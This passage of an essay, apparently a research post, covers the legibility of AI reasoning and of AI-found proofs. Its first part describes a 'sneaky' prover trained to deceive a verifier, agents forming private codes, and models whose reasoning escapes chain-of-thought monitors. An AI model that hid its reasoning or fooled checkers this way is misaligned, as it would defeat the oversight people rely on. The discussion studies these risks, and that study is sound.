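1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepts.
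3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

The sneaky prover makes private codes less useful. If the helpful prover and the verifier began to mark correct solutions with a certain phrase, the sneaky prover could copy it, and the verifier would have to stop relying on it. Signs of correctness that are hard to fake, such as steps the verifier can check, should stay useful longer. In Hanabi, by contrast, nobody gains by forging a hint, so arbitrary meanings survive.

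As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in training. The method therefore passed a real test of compatibility with people. But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training against a weak checker therefore produces clearer arguments from a model trained to be correct and more convincing false arguments from a model trained to deceive.

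Training for readability can also lower accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid this loss. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions looked easier to read, but the researchers had not yet tested them on people. A translated solution may be all that a mathematician needs, but it is less useful for finding out whether the solver took a shortcut, because the translator sees only the finished solution and not the computation behind it.

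### Messages between agents

When several agents share a reward and can send each other messages, the convention argument applies directly. Sullivan and Koller describe two older studies in which codes developed. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained simple agents from scratch, giving them a set of abstract symbols and rewarding them for reaching goals. The agents invented a code in which they combined symbols to express more complex meanings, somewhat as people combine words. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) started from small language models and trained them on games in which one agent has to tell another which object it means. The language still drifted, and some words changed meaning.

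Both studies used networks far smaller than current language models. They show that a shared reward can produce a private code, but not how quickly this would happen in agents already fluent in English. Most agents that exchange messages today also work with people, tools and models from other companies, so a private code would work badly for them, as it does with varied partners in Overcooked. The risk should be greatest where developers train a fixed team of copies together and reward it for short messages. Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) trained language models to form new shorthand with a partner during a conversation. They wanted the shorthand to make communication with people more efficient, so the human partner shares the code.

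### Whether reasoning will stay readable

The best reason to expect readable reasoning is that current models still need to write. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 calculations in sequence, and a model can do 100 of them between one written token and the next. It then has to write at least ten tokens, and these have to carry what it has worked out so far. The text will probably stay in English, because the model has learned to reason that way and reinforcement learning tends to make small changes. Rewarding the use of one language also reduced the performance of DeepSeek's model only slightly. Most models are also poor at disguising their reasoning on purpose.

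However, the amount a model has to write can change. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim explains that the technique, recurrent depth, lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. If the model in the example could do 200 calculations between tokens, it would need to write only five tokens.

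OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little reasoning without writing it out. If so, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Pachocki said OpenAI is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

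Critics worry mainly about the models that will follow Astra. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research. He did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor, but he feared that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. Ryan Greenblatt, the group's chief scientist, thinks later models might reason almost entirely without text. Companies have a commercial reason to add depth, because it can make a small, cheap model perform better.

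Even without a new architecture, models can come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. This prediction deserves some weight because the company behind it relies on monitoring and has said it wants to preserve it. However, the prediction rests on indirect measures that the researchers call imperfect.

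The game evidence is most relevant to the danger that models will write in a language of their own. So far, that drift has been modest, and developers have several ways to limit it. They have fewer ways to stop a model from leaving things out, which can happen because a penalty is badly placed or because the model no longer needs notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, which, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. Such reports would be most informative if they included how well each model does when it can't write anything down, since a model that can solve hard problems that way could write perfectly clear reasoning and still leave out most of the work.

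## Proofs found by AI and whether people can follow them

A proof that passes a computer's check has no gaps, even though the language model that wrote it may have left most of its work out of its reasoning text. So we can ask whether people understand such a proof without wondering whether it is right.

Proof is also the advanced task that most resembles chess and Go. The position is what the prover still has to show, a move is a step that the rules of logic allow, and the prover wins when nothing is left to show. No information is hidden, so the prover has no reason to bluff or choose at random. People made the rules and usually choose the problems too.

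Unlike a chess player, a prover has no opponent. This makes learning harder. A Go program that trains against a copy of itself always has an opponent of equal strength, whereas a prover gets no reward from a hard problem until it solves it. But having no opponent also makes the result safer. KataGo lost to a trap because its network evaluated a group of stones incorrectly. A similar error can make a prover miss a proof, but any false proof would still fail the check.

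### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². To prove this, start with n = 0, where both sides are zero. Then suppose the claim holds for n, and add the next odd number:

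n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

Lean can check a proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n². But a person may also want to know why adding odd numbers produces squares. If n² dots are arranged in a square, the next odd number of dots fits around two sides as an L-shaped strip, which makes the next larger square. Lean can check the proof without this picture, and it would accept the same algebra with 10,000 unnecessary steps added.

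Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. For example, someone might want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly define "prime" as any odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. People still have to read the definitions and the statement, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

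The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows that software can check a proof too long for people to understand by reading it through. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude models in November 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a Lean archive of 17 million lines, which would take 197 days to read at one line a second without sleeping. The length exaggerates the difficulty, because Lean proofs spell out steps that mathematicians skip, but nobody will learn why the hypothesis is true by reading the archive from start to finish.

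### AlphaProof and the human inheritance

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is the well-known proof system closest to self-play. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. The program tries to prove a very large number of formal statements, Lean checks its attempts, and training makes the successful steps more likely. For a hard problem, it also practises on variations of that problem, which gives it easier problems to solve along the way. In 2024 it solved three difficult competition problems. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, complained, according to Scientific American, that more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

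AlphaProof produces much of its own training material, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it starts from a language model trained on human mathematics. The general models behind the 2026 results learned from even more human mathematics. Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that their training data includes theories that mathematicians have spent centuries rebuilding into a clear form. When such a model uses a familiar method, it may have learned it from this data rather than found it independently. The same problem arose with AlphaStar, which learned from human games.

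The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a cleaner experiment, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, calls the "AlphaZero Test". A prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. In its original form, the conjecture concerns the coefficients that appear when we multiply out

q · (1 − q)²⁴ · (1 − q²)²⁴ · (1 − q³)²⁴ · … = q − 24q² + 252q³ − …

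The conjecture is that for every prime p, the coefficient of q^p lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). At p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using geometric tools that nobody would guess from its statement. If a prover developed similar geometry without having read about it, then the problem itself probably leads to those ideas. If it found a completely different proof, that would suggest that people's approach depended more on the history of their mathematics.

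### Familiar methods in unfamiliar places

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The models had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, three proofs had to be withdrawn and 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

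Some experts recognised their own methods in the papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he has used several times, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart" used the trick and two papers built on it. Sauer knew the method but would not have predicted where it appeared. Go players had a similar reaction to AlphaGo's early use of the 3-3 invasion.

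An AI system can also arrive at nearly the same proof as a person. Ronnie Cheng had finished but not yet released a paper on matroids, which are abstract models of independence, when he gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) retells an account by Cheng and two colleagues that Danus wrote a proof equivalent to Cheng's without access to it. This is one problem, and Cheng had already solved it with existing methods. We should expect more agreement on such problems than on ones that had defeated people for decades.

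### Four weeks with the Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, concerns lists of equations of the form

x_i − x_j = b (mod p)

where "mod p" means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by p. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find by choosing one value and working out the rest. But the equations may conflict. For example, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₂ − x₃ = 1 together imply x₁ − x₃ = 2, so a third equation, x₁ − x₃ = 1, can't also hold. The conjecture is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard for large enough p. This means that an efficient method would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody knows one.

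OpenAI's release included a proof with a Lean version. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, started reading it that night. Her husband, Aaronson, published her text messages to him in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. When she asked GPT-6 Astra what one component achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. The proof depended on a new code, which she called "some alien craziness". A code of this kind is a way of writing a message with so much redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors.

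By the end of October, she was explaining the proof to other experts. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, says that she had spent essentially all her time on it for weeks, working with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with Astra. She gave two talks in Berkeley and then, on 4 November, a three-hour lecture in Austin to almost 200 people. In the lecture's abstract, she described the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". She explained in the lecture where earlier attempts using the Hadamard code, a standard tool, got stuck and how the new code avoids the obstacle.

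In about four weeks she had gone from calling the new code alien to calling it a variation on a known code, although the proof had not changed. How strange a result seems at first is therefore a poor guide to whether people can learn from it. She also found smaller ideas in the proof that could be useful elsewhere, including a probability bound that uses a trick with harmonic numbers.

After three hours, the explanation still had not reached the soundness analysis, the part that rules out undeserved passes on the test. Experts were still working on a full written version in November. Moshkovitz suspects that there may be a more natural proof based on a different code.

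### Other results and who explains them

New results arrived while experts were still studying the Unique Games proof, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which we have to set n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, with three variables in each condition. It claims that any method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. In late October, an OpenAI model found a method whose running time Aaronson gives as roughly

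e^(n/√(log n))

If we ignore constants, the exponent per variable is 0.38 for a thousand variables and 0.27 for a million. It approaches zero as the number of variables grows, so the method eventually beats cⁿ for every c above 1. When Aaronson heard the news, he wrote that people were still struggling to digest the earlier results.

The third case is a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the formula is a polynomial of degree d and its value varies enough, at least one bit has a substantial influence on the value. A program can then read that bit, simplify the formula and repeat until the value is almost settled, which rules out one kind of large quantum speedup. The company Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove that some bit always has an influence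 of at least about 1/d⁶.

When the company announced the proof in November, four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. The company had told Aaronson about the result several weeks earlier, so the experts may also have had weeks to study it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had checked it and because people closer to the subject had understood it. Most mathematicians relied on specialists before AI too, but until recently the person who found a proof could at least explain it.

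These are all famous problems, which attract experts quickly, but less prominent results may take much longer to attract them. Tao describes dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. No expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of these proofs, and some of the people who submitted proofs say they aren't qualified to do so themselves.

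### Bad writing and complicated proofs

Experts complain about the writing more consistently than about the ideas. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen examines a proof about players who share entangled particles and play many copies of a game at once. The proof covers the standard set-up at length, but the step Yuen considers crucial, a transformation that lines up the quantum states, appears deep in the paper without comment. Tao has noticed the same pattern in AI-written mathematics generally.

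Polishing AI-written proofs further could make them harder to learn from. Tao argues that details in human papers, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, help readers see where the author struggled and where to slow down. If a model writes every step with the same ease, the proof may be pleasant to read but lack these signals.

Rewriting can fix a badly organised paper, but not an argument that is itself hard to follow. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem AI had solved describes a proof that looked well written but offered little intuition and a lot of notation. Most mathematicians would have decided that the approach was getting too complicated and tried something simpler, but the AI kept going. People give up on ugly arguments partly because long calculations tire them and lead to mistakes. A model has less reason to stop, especially if its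 training rewards only correct answers, just as AlphaGo Zero had no reason to win by more than half a point. In such cases, readers need a different proof, which takes further research to find.

Some AI proofs are easier to follow. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, experts graded the solutions for correctness and exposition. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But the mathematicians who contributed these problems had already solved them, so existing methods were enough.

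### Counting solutions and counting explanations

If AI mostly found counterexamples, people might have little to learn from its results. The Jacobian conjecture said that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. Anthropic's Fable model disproved it in three or more dimensions. A reader can check such a counterexample just by working out some derivatives and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Weinreich finds this one easy to verify by hand, but much harder to see where it came from.

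Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. Most of the results are general proofs, so AI is good at more than searching for counterexamples. A general proof has to give some reason why a statement holds in every case, even if readers struggle to find that reason.

This count measures solved problems, but many mathematicians care more about understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, because people needed that insight to find it. Mathematicians then used talks, discussions and simplifications to turn the solution into something a student could learn. The medallists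 worry that producing solutions faster and faster could harm this process.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks interpreting an AI's proof may similarly take "a village of mathematicians".

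The Unique Games case supports both sides, because mathematicians did interpret the proof, but it took several leading experts weeks. At one result a month, one such group would need 31 years to interpret all 372 of OpenAI's results. Most of the results are probably easier than Unique Games, and many groups can work at once, but AI systems also keep producing new proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000.

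Experience with a problem may also become scarce. Moshkovitz could explain what was new in the proof partly because she knew why the older approaches had failed. If AI solves problems before people have spent years on them, fewer people will have that knowledge. Mathematics is cumulative, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Once AI has solved a problem, people have less reason to spend years on it, whereas professional Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the programs become. Weinreich argues that mathematicians come to understand a proof by writing it up, and that reading someone else's version is a poor substitute. To encourage people to explain proofs, he suggests that journals recognise anyone who demonstrates full understanding of a result as its co-owner. Tao would go further and publish a result only if its authors can give a clear,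 expert-level talk about it.

AI can also help explain a proof, as Astra did for Moshkovitz, but then it is harder to tell what the people have understood. Tao published a "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample and disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to score one point out of two without understanding either game.

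A good test would be to have mathematicians study an AI's proof and then work, without AI, on a new problem that its main idea can solve. Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero took this kind of test when they were given new puzzles to solve. Among the mathematical cases, Pass's generalisation of OpenAI's matrix multiplication trick comes closest, because it required using the idea and not just restating it.
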